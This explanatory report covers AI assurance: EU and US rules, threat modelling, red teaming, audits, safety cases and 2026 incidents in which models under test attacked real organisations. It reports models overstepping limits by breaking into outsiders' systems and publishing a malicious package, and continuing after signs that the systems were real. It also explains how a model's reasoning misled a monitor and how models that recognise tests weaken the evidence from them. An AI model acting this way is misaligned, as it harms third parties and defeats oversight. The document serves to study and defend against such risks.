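Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses. Every listed category except biometrics uses "internal control", which does not involve a notified body (an approved outside assessor), according to SpringLex, an unofficial copy of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* gives the steps: the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documents against the requirements, and checks its design and development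 process.

Biometric systems are the exception. According to the European Commission's summary in *Article 43*, their providers can choose between self-assessment and a notified body if they have applied the official standards, but must use a notified body if they haven't. For AI in products, the amended text in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, leaves the choice of procedure to existing product laws. A manufacturer does not have to use an outside assessor merely because a product has a high-risk AI system as a safety component.

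A conformance audit, as the term is used here, requires an independent auditor, so a self-assessment does not count as one. The EU will hold providers of hiring tools to far broader requirements than New York City's Local Law 144 does, but unlike the city, it will not require an independent auditor.

According to The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes to a continuously learning system do not count if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A new attack is not a modification, so it does not trigger a new assessment, even if it makes the old test results unreliable. The provider must still monitor the system after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan that monitoring.

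The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and requires their developers to carry out adversarial testing, which makes red teaming a legal duty. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice provides more detail. Developers who sign the code agree to model how each serious risk could lead to harm, evaluate the model before release and bring in independent evaluators. They can go without independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to revisit their conclusions when something undermines them, such as new tools or a serious incident. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. Signing is voluntary. Developers can use the code to show how they comply with the Act, but the Council of the European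 Union notes that codes of this kind do not create a legal presumption of compliance.

The baseline for AI cyber security from ETSI, a European standards organisation, covers more of a system's life than the laws do. It calls for threat modelling, including when a setting is introduced or updated. It also calls for security testing before release and after any major update, which it treats as a new version, and for secure disposal of data and models when the system is retired. The standard is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it.

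California's law, as enacted in 2025, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the statute defines these mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody would probably not count. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

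Most of these duties take effect when a developer releases or sells something. But in the summer of 2026, several developers reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

### The test environment that was open to the internet

The four break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed between July and September all happened during security exercises that Irregular had built. In each exercise, a model had to break into a simulated network to find a piece of secret information. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but there was one because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with its contractor. In the case that was most serious for the victim, Opus 4.7 obtained several hundred rows of a company's live data. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

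Other developers had problems with the same environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them.

Irregular used threat modelling to decide what to test. Its analysis had identified a malicious employee at a medium-sized company as an important danger, so its engineers built an exercise to find out whether a model could help such a person. A threat model of the exercise itself would have started from a different diagram, with the model as the attacker, the edge of the test network as the trust boundary, and the assumption "no internet access" written next to that boundary. If the modeller had also recorded what would happen if the assumption was wrong, as Van Landuyt and Joosen's work on assumptions suggests, the modeller would have noted that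 an agent with orders to break in, no list of permitted targets and none of the usual safeguards could attack strangers.

This is easy to say in hindsight. Anthropic explains that the danger was easy to overlook because an exercise made up entirely of fictional companies can seem low-risk. A threat modeller might have thought so too. Even a good one could not have told from the diagram that the connection was open, but the entry on the list would have given somebody a reason to check.

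A configuration audit would have needed less imagination. The criterion would be that nothing can leave the test network except the connection to the model, and one attempt to reach an outside address would have shown whether the network met it. Anthropic agrees that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. But the auditor would have needed the right criterion. Irregular argues that some exercises need internet access to be realistic, so an auditor working only from the contractor's documents might have thought the open connection was deliberate. Comparing the network settings with the instructions to the model would have revealed the contradiction, because the instructions said there was no internet access.

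Trial runs would have been a poor substitute. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a trial of 300 runs would show no incidents 97% of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰), and the testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The open connection could have been found before the first run.

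Anthropic had spent months on security. From April it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and it set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic concedes that this effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". An audit of only Anthropic's own clusters would have missed the contractor's open network.

One of the failures occurred despite a check. Irregular normally looks up the name of each fictional company to make sure that no real company uses it. For one exercise, the search missed a little-known website, and several models attacked it. Even a perfect search would soon have been out of date, because people register new domains all the time. Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run.

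### Two incidents that the same audit would have missed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July without any misconfiguration. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a routine test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's conditions, so an auditor who compared the network settings with the plan would have found that they matched.

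OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events, reports that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. A threat modeller could have found this omission in the plan by asking what an agent might do with that access. AISI's monitoring limited the damage. The test began on 25 July, an unusual transfer of data revealed the agents' activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour.

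In the break-out that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, its models escaped from a sealed environment through a flaw that nobody knew about. An auditor would have found the environment sealed, as intended. Finding such a flaw in advance takes a red team that attacks the environment itself. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to attack the environment with the model they are about to test, under close supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to verify the configuration before every evaluation, state which targets are permitted, and confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for a way around it.

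### What a sealed network would have hidden

If someone had closed the connection at Irregular, no outsider would have suffered, but Anthropic would have learned less about its models. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September because it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 record with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

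Red teaming is the method for finding such a tendency, but Anthropic's pre-release tests did not find it. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. Anthropic has since added one. A limitation that is hard to remove is that the new exercise is still a simulation, so a model that concludes it is in one is correct.

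Monitoring during the tests might have stopped the runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours, but the choice of monitor matters. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when tried on the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents can block an action before it happens, and they reliably caught the behaviour in the models and attacks Anthropic has tried so far.

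## How the findings are combined into one judgement of risk

The email assistant's owner now has a list of six threats, a report of 300 failed attacks, and an audit that found confirmation missing on three of 60 accounts. The managers have to decide whether to leave the assistant as it is, change it or switch it off. To decide, they need an estimate of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards working as they actually do, and none of the three documents contains one.

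### How each method feeds the others

A threat model gives the red team its targets. In computer security, according to Sinha and colleagues, a red team writes down the goals, resources and usual methods of a particular kind of attacker, then imitates that attacker. They want AI red teams to do the same, because a system has far more possible weaknesses than a team can test. For example, a tester imitating an outsider who has only an email account won't spend time typing instructions into the email assistant's chat window, which the outsider can't use. Without an explicit threat model, they argue, researchers chase small gains in attack success rate and overlook easier routes to the same harm. Critics have made this complaint about jailbreaks that extract information anyone could find with a web search.

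Sinha and colleagues also describe an opposing view, that AI is so different from other software that computer security methods would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. They reply that attackers ignore the distinction between AI and other software. That is a good reason to test the whole system, but a fixed list of risks can still narrow the search. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three published methods, and each covered at most four of nine relevant risks. A red team using only one of those lists would not look for the other five or six.

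A sensible compromise is for testers to work from the list for part of the campaign and explore freely for the rest. They can also write their own list before they see the modeller's. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, recommend this order to outside reviewers, so that the developer's account of the dangers doesn't bias them.

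The modeller then uses the red team's results to correct the threat model. The modeller had guessed that the model follows 2% of hostile emails, and after the red team's 300 failed attempts, replaces that guess with an upper limit of 1%. If a tester gets a file out through an automatically loaded image, the modeller has to reopen that branch of the attack tree and look for similar routes, such as link previews.

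Auditors check the facts that the other two methods rely on. The threat modeller assumed that every outgoing message would need confirmation, and the red team tested copies that had confirmation turned on. The auditors found that roughly one account in 20 did not require it for every message.

### A table that links each threat to its evidence

The simplest way to bring the results together is a table with one row for each threat. The one below continues the invented example.

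| Threat | Safeguard | Test | Audit check | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction sends out a confidential file | Confirmation step | 300 hostile emails, none obeyed | 60 accounts, three without confirmation | Do employees notice such messages? Can images carry data out? |
| A false supplier's bank details reach an employee as genuine | Staff phone the supplier before changing payment details | None | None | Does anyone phone when the assistant sounds sure? |
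| Misleading text in a shared file reaches the answers | Limits on who can edit shared files | None | None | How many people can edit them? |
| The log doesn't show who confirmed a message | Automatic logging | None | None | Does the log survive a software update? |
| An employee opens a forbidden file through the assistant | The assistant uses the employee's own access rights | None | None | Do the rights also apply to its memory? |
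| The assistant attaches the wrong file to an honest reply | Confirmation step | None | The same 60 accounts | Do employees open attachments before confirming? |

The gaps are easier to see in this table than in three separate reports. Attack tests have addressed one of the six threats. Counting the audit as well raises the total to two, because the confirmation step guards against both the hidden instruction and the wrong attachment. Relying on one step for both threats is also a weakness, because a single administrator who turns it off removes the safeguard against both.

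Each row also needs a note of what would make its evidence out of date, such as a new model version for the test or changed settings for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include explicit assumptions and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds.

Published benchmark scores are easy for a manager to get, but they can fill fewer rows of the "test" column than one would expect from the number of scores available.

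### How much of the threat list public benchmarks cover

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) checked which kinds of attack on language models public benchmarks test. They used an AI model to extract attacks from 932 research papers, sorted them into a catalogue of 507 types, and placed each type in a grid of 24 cells. The four rows, based on STRIDE, are the attacker's aims: harmful output, misuse of the system's tools, stolen information and disrupted service. The six columns are the defences an attack gets around. For example, a persuasive story gets around the model's safety training, a coded message gets around input filters, and a planted instruction gets around the boundary between trusted and untrusted text.

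The researchers then read the documentation of three leading benchmarks and marked the cells each one tests. HarmBench covers four cells, all in the row for harmful output, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, both cover the same two cells, for planted instructions that make an agent misuse tools or steal information. Together the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%, but only four if partly covered cells don't count. Three more benchmarks added no new cells.

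InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and HarmBench shares none with either, although the paper says the three main benchmarks have no overlapping cells. A developer who runs only InjecAgent and AgentDojo tests those two cells twice and learns nothing about the other 22.

None of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt service or attacks that work on the model's internal processing. One of these attacks made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as much text before answering, which the model's owner has to pay for. Another cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. The email assistant's threat list also omits denial of service, so if such an attack ever matters to the company, good benchmark scores will not show whether the assistant can withstand it.

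Counting attack types instead of cells gives much higher coverage. About 80% of the 507 attack types fall in cells that the benchmarks cover, because researchers have studied those cells most. Iyer and colleagues reject this figure as a measure of coverage because it equates how much a threat has been studied with how important it is. Their objection is reasonable, but counting cells is hardly better, since it gives a rare attack on a model's internals the same weight as the whole field of prompt injection. Neither percentage measures how much of a particular company's risk has been tested. For the email assistant, the tool-misuse cell that InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover matters more than most of the others put together.

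The sorting is also imperfect. A second AI model that reclassified 200 of the attacks chose the same cell for 80.5% of them. One of the six covered cells contains none of the 507 types, although two benchmarks test it. These details don't affect the main gaps, because an empty row stays empty however finely it is divided. Developers' private tests may fill some of the gaps, but customers can't see those tests.

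The catalogue also shows why it helps to reason about a system as well as read about it. The researchers added 106 of the 507 types themselves because no paper in their collection mentioned them. One is an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation, the same threat that was added to the email assistant's list once someone drew the calendar on its diagram.

### From three findings to a number of leaks

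For the hidden instruction, the company has enough numbers to attempt a calculation. The red team's limit on the follow rate is 1%, and the threat modeller guessed that confirmation stops 90% of the resulting messages. If every account had the confirmation step, 1,000 hostile emails would lead to at most

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1.0 expected leak

But the audit found the step missing on 5% of accounts, where nothing stops the message. If hostile emails reach all accounts equally, 95% of them meet a safeguard that lets a tenth through and 5% meet none:

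1,000 × 0.01 × (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1) = 10 × 0.145 = 1.45 expected leaks

The unprotected accounts receive one email in 20 and contribute 0.5 of the 1.45 leaks, which is more than a third. If an attacker sends all 1,000 emails to those accounts, confirmation stops nothing:

1,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10 expected leaks

The attacker doesn't need to see the settings to do this. Someone who sends the same email to 50 employees and receives a file from two of them will write to those two again.

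These results look equally precise, but the inputs behind them deserve very different amounts of trust.

| Input | Value | Source | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails a year | 1,000 | Past years | Assumption that next year will be similar |
| Emails the model follows | Up to 1% | 300 failed attempts | Upper bound at 95% confidence, for the attacks tried |
| Messages employees stop | 90% | Threat modeller's guess | Assumption |
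| Accounts without confirmation | 5% | Audit sample | Estimate, plausibly 1% to 14% |
| Targets | All accounts equally, or only the unprotected ones | Nobody has checked | Assumption |
| Routes around confirmation | None | Threat model | Assumption |

The next table starts from 1.45 and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Expected leaks a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.45 |
| Confirmation is missing on 14% of accounts | 2.3 |
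| The red team's attempts were correlated, so the limit on the follow rate is 1.9% | 2.8 |
| Employees stop only half of the messages | 5.3 |
| Attackers write only to unprotected accounts | 10 |
| Data can leave through an automatically loaded image | 10 |

The company can use this to decide what to work on next. The 90% has the weakest support of all the percentages and a large effect on the answer, so a trial with real employees would be more useful than another 300 attacks on the model. Turning confirmation on everywhere takes even less work, brings the estimate back to 1.0 and leaves no unprotected accounts for attackers to find.

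### Why the product is not a 95% bound

The 95% confidence applies only to the 1% follow rate, but a manager may wrongly apply it to the 1.45 as well. The 5% is a best estimate, and the true share of unprotected accounts could easily be higher. The 90% is a guess and has no confidence level.

Better data on the other inputs would only partly solve the problem, because combining bounds lowers the confidence the company can claim. Suppose it had a 95% bound for each of the three percentages. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%, and the company could claim only 85% confidence in the combined result. To claim 95%, it would need about 98.3% confidence in each bound, and the same 300 clean attempts would then give a limit of about 1.4% instead of 1%.

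The figure of 1.45 leaks a year is an upper estimate rather than a forecast, because it uses the highest follow rate that is still plausible. The real rate may be far lower. If the model follows one hostile email in 1,000, the expected number of leaks is about 0.15 a year, or one every seven years. The expected number is an average over many such years. At an average of 1.45, the company would have about a 23% chance of a year without any leak, so a first year without one would prove very little about the true rate.

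The company could avoid the multiplication by testing everything at once. It would send hostile emails to ordinary accounts, let real employees decide what to confirm, and count the files that got out. This test needs fewer assumptions, but 300 attempts without a leak would give an upper limit of 1%, or 10 leaks a year, which is much higher than 1.45. Measuring the parts separately gives a lower figure only because the company relies on a guess about its employees.

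Separate measurements also show which safeguard is reducing the risk. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that AI companies should test their models both with and without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach in its members' safety frameworks. A developer first tests whether the model has a dangerous capability, then applies and tests safeguards, and finally judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

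The final step is to judge, rather than calculate, whether the risk is acceptable. A company that handles only lunch orders might accept 1.45 leaks a year, but one that handles payroll files probably shouldn't.

### When the findings disagree

Suppose the auditor finds confirmation turned on for every account, but the red team still gets a file out. If the file left inside an automatically loaded image, the safeguard didn't cover that route, and the company needs a broader audit criterion as well as a repair. If an employee confirmed the message, the safeguard worked as designed, but the employee missed the attack. The test copy may also have had different settings from the accounts the auditor saw, which someone can check in an afternoon. In any of these cases, the audit's pass is no reason to doubt the leak, because the auditor checked only that a confirmation window appears.

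The email assistant's actual results conflict in the opposite direction. The attacks failed, but the audit found accounts without the confirmation safeguard. The company should restore it even if it fully accepts the red team's finding that the model resisted all 300 emails. On the unprotected accounts, the model's resistance is now the only defence, and a new version can behave worse than the old one, as happened in Anthropic's simulated security exercise.

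A threat that nobody has tested, such as the false bank details, is the hardest to handle honestly. People writing a summary tend to turn an empty cell into "no issues found". With no attempts, the formula behind the rule of three correctly leaves every failure rate possible, including 100%. The company can test the threat, change the design so that the threat no longer matters, or accept it. If the company accepts it, a named manager should write down why, so that there is someone to ask if the company pays a fraudster's invoice.

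Averaging the scores would hide all three problems. If a company scored the red-team result 9 out of 10, the audit 5 and the untested threat a neutral 5, the average would be a respectable 6.3, even though an attacker could still take the payroll file from an unprotected account.

### Safety cases

When a system's failure could kill people, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The aviation, rail and car industries have since adopted it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

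A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each one is specific enough for evidence to support it. The email assistant's might begin like this:

- Hidden instructions in email will cause no more than two expected leaks in the coming year.
  - The model follows at most 1% of hostile emails. *Evidence: the red team's 300 attempts.*
  - Employees stop at least 90% of the resulting messages. *Evidence: none.*
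  - At least 95% of accounts require confirmation. *Evidence: the audit sample, which is too small to establish this.*
  - Attackers don't single out the other accounts. *Evidence: none.*
  - Data can't leave by any other route. *Evidence: none.*

The arithmetic gives 1.45, which is below two, but the case fails because three of its five supporting claims have no evidence. The main advantage of setting out the case over giving a single number is that a reader who disagrees can point to the line they think is wrong.

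Reviewers call a doubt that could overturn the argument a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building and checking such cases, distinguishes evidence that is too weak or irrelevant to support a claim from evidence that the claim is false. It compares looking for defeaters to looking for hazards in a machine. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers AI developers a checklist for the search, which includes whether they have looked for evidence against the claim and whether the argument depends on having thought of every relevant case.

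For example, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its frontier model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of these abilities in tests.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the case from outside. They praised its clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but disputed the first part with counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software release. Both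 incidents happened without stealth, when one bad change went through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed.

The CrowdStrike example is strong, but Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerned a model deliberately causing harm. Still, a hostile model with access to the same kind of channel would need to get only one change past its overseers, so good results on stealth tests are less reassuring than DeepMind's argument suggests.

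On the second part, Barrett and colleagues found that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model couldn't do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use. They also objected that tests of a finished product can't justify a high-stakes release without evidence about how the organisation works. An audit can supply that kind of evidence. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the release or had meant it only as research. If it was research, their standard was harsh.

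### When the same evidence counts twice

Several pieces of evidence support a claim more strongly than one piece does only if their results could have differed. Suppose the email assistant's red team and its supplier each report a clean test, and each result alone would cut the odds that the system is unsafe to a tenth of what they were. Someone who starts at a 50% probability that it is unsafe and treats the tests as independent will apply both reductions and end at about 1%. But if the supplier used the same emails and the same program to judge the answers, the second test repeats the first, and the probability stays at the 9% or so that one test gives.

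*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes that independent sources should add to each other and dependent ones should be averaged, so that repetition doesn't raise confidence. It is difficult to know which rule applies. Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's stealth tests less independent than one would expect from their number, and they declined to give an overall figure partly because the evidence overlapped.

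A model that recognises tests can create the same dependence among tests that look very different. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits what all the tests together can show. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model would recognise every test and behave well throughout. Then it has at least a 20% chance of a perfect record, however many tests there are. Even if a safe model always produces a perfect record, someone who starts with a 50% estimate that the model is unsafe can't get below 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. Going lower requires evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests, such as logs of real use or a design that keeps it away from the payroll files.

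Different methods can also share an assumption and so miss the same risk. The email assistant's threat modeller assumed that data leave only through the sending program, and the auditor's criterion covers only mail. If the red team also counted a leak only when a message reached an outside mailbox, all three would miss a file that left inside an image. A manager could easily mistake their agreement for three separate confirmations. The remedy is to write each assumption next to every finding that depends on it and to test the assumptions that appear most often.

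### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, reports that the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as an independent adviser.

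In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said the Nimrod safety case had left 40% of the risks without a proper resolution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod took no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. He called the result "paper safety" and argued that the document made the aircraft more dangerous by making people feel secure. Auditors missed these problems because they tended to check whether the process had been followed and seldom asked whether the argument was any good.

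Some AI researchers have similar doubts. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. This could happen because a team that has to argue for safety will look for evidence that supports its case, and a long document full of diagrams can hide that nobody tested the central claim.

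In the speech, Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The inquiry recommended making them shorter and writing them inside the organisation, with help from the people who operate the equipment. It also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this name.

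They reply to the critics that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the practice. In aviation, they point out, an aircraft is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety. AI developers tend to write the safety case at the end, to justify releasing a finished model. On this view, a safety case that starts with the first design and continues until the model is retired is the evidence-gathering that Greenblatt wants.

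The reply is persuasive about what a safety case should be, but the Nimrod's owners had decades of engineering practice, good intentions and an independent adviser, and still produced a bad one. A more practical protection is to appoint somebody to argue the opposite. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system in DeepMind's safety case was not safe to release, and wrote three "counter-cases" against the case's main supports. The email assistant's owner could do this in a day by asking the administrators, who know which managers wanted confirmation turned off, how they would get a file out.

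### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

A finding reduces the risk only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines what happened after such evidence appeared. It covers March 2023 to August 2026 and draws on 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

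The researchers classed 211 of these as unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that could matter for safety under the developers' own frameworks. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company said publicly that the finding had prompted it. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

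The Belfer Center study measures how often the public can confirm a response to a finding, so the 86% is not the share of findings that companies ignored. A developer might fix a weakness without announcing it, to avoid telling attackers where to look, or might fix it in the next model without crediting anyone. It might also dispute the finding, as Anthropic did with the claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Someone judging the residual risk from outside can also see only the public record, so if it shows no repair, the cautious assumption is that the weakness is still there.

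Companies also strongly influence which findings exist. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that frontier developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most outside tests have been run before release and only through the model's external interface, which reveals little about a developer's internal systems. Problems inside a company are therefore less likely to appear among the 1,120 findings.

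Even when one developer fixes a weakness quickly, other developers' models may still have it. Sinha and colleagues recall that researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which fixed it. Google later released models with the same weakness.

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal rules for response, repair and follow-up could make companies more consistent. Computer security has an informal version of these rules. Sinha and colleagues describe a custom in which the red team has to demonstrate a weakness and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the organisation it attacked has to work with the team on a remedy.

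The email assistant's owner can do the same by adding three columns to its table, for the person responsible, the deadline and the result that will close the row. For the row on missing confirmations, the head of IT might have two weeks to turn on the confirmation step for every account and prevent anyone from turning it off. That row would close when the auditor has exported all the settings and found no exceptions. The row on whether employees notice a hostile message would stay open until somebody tests this.
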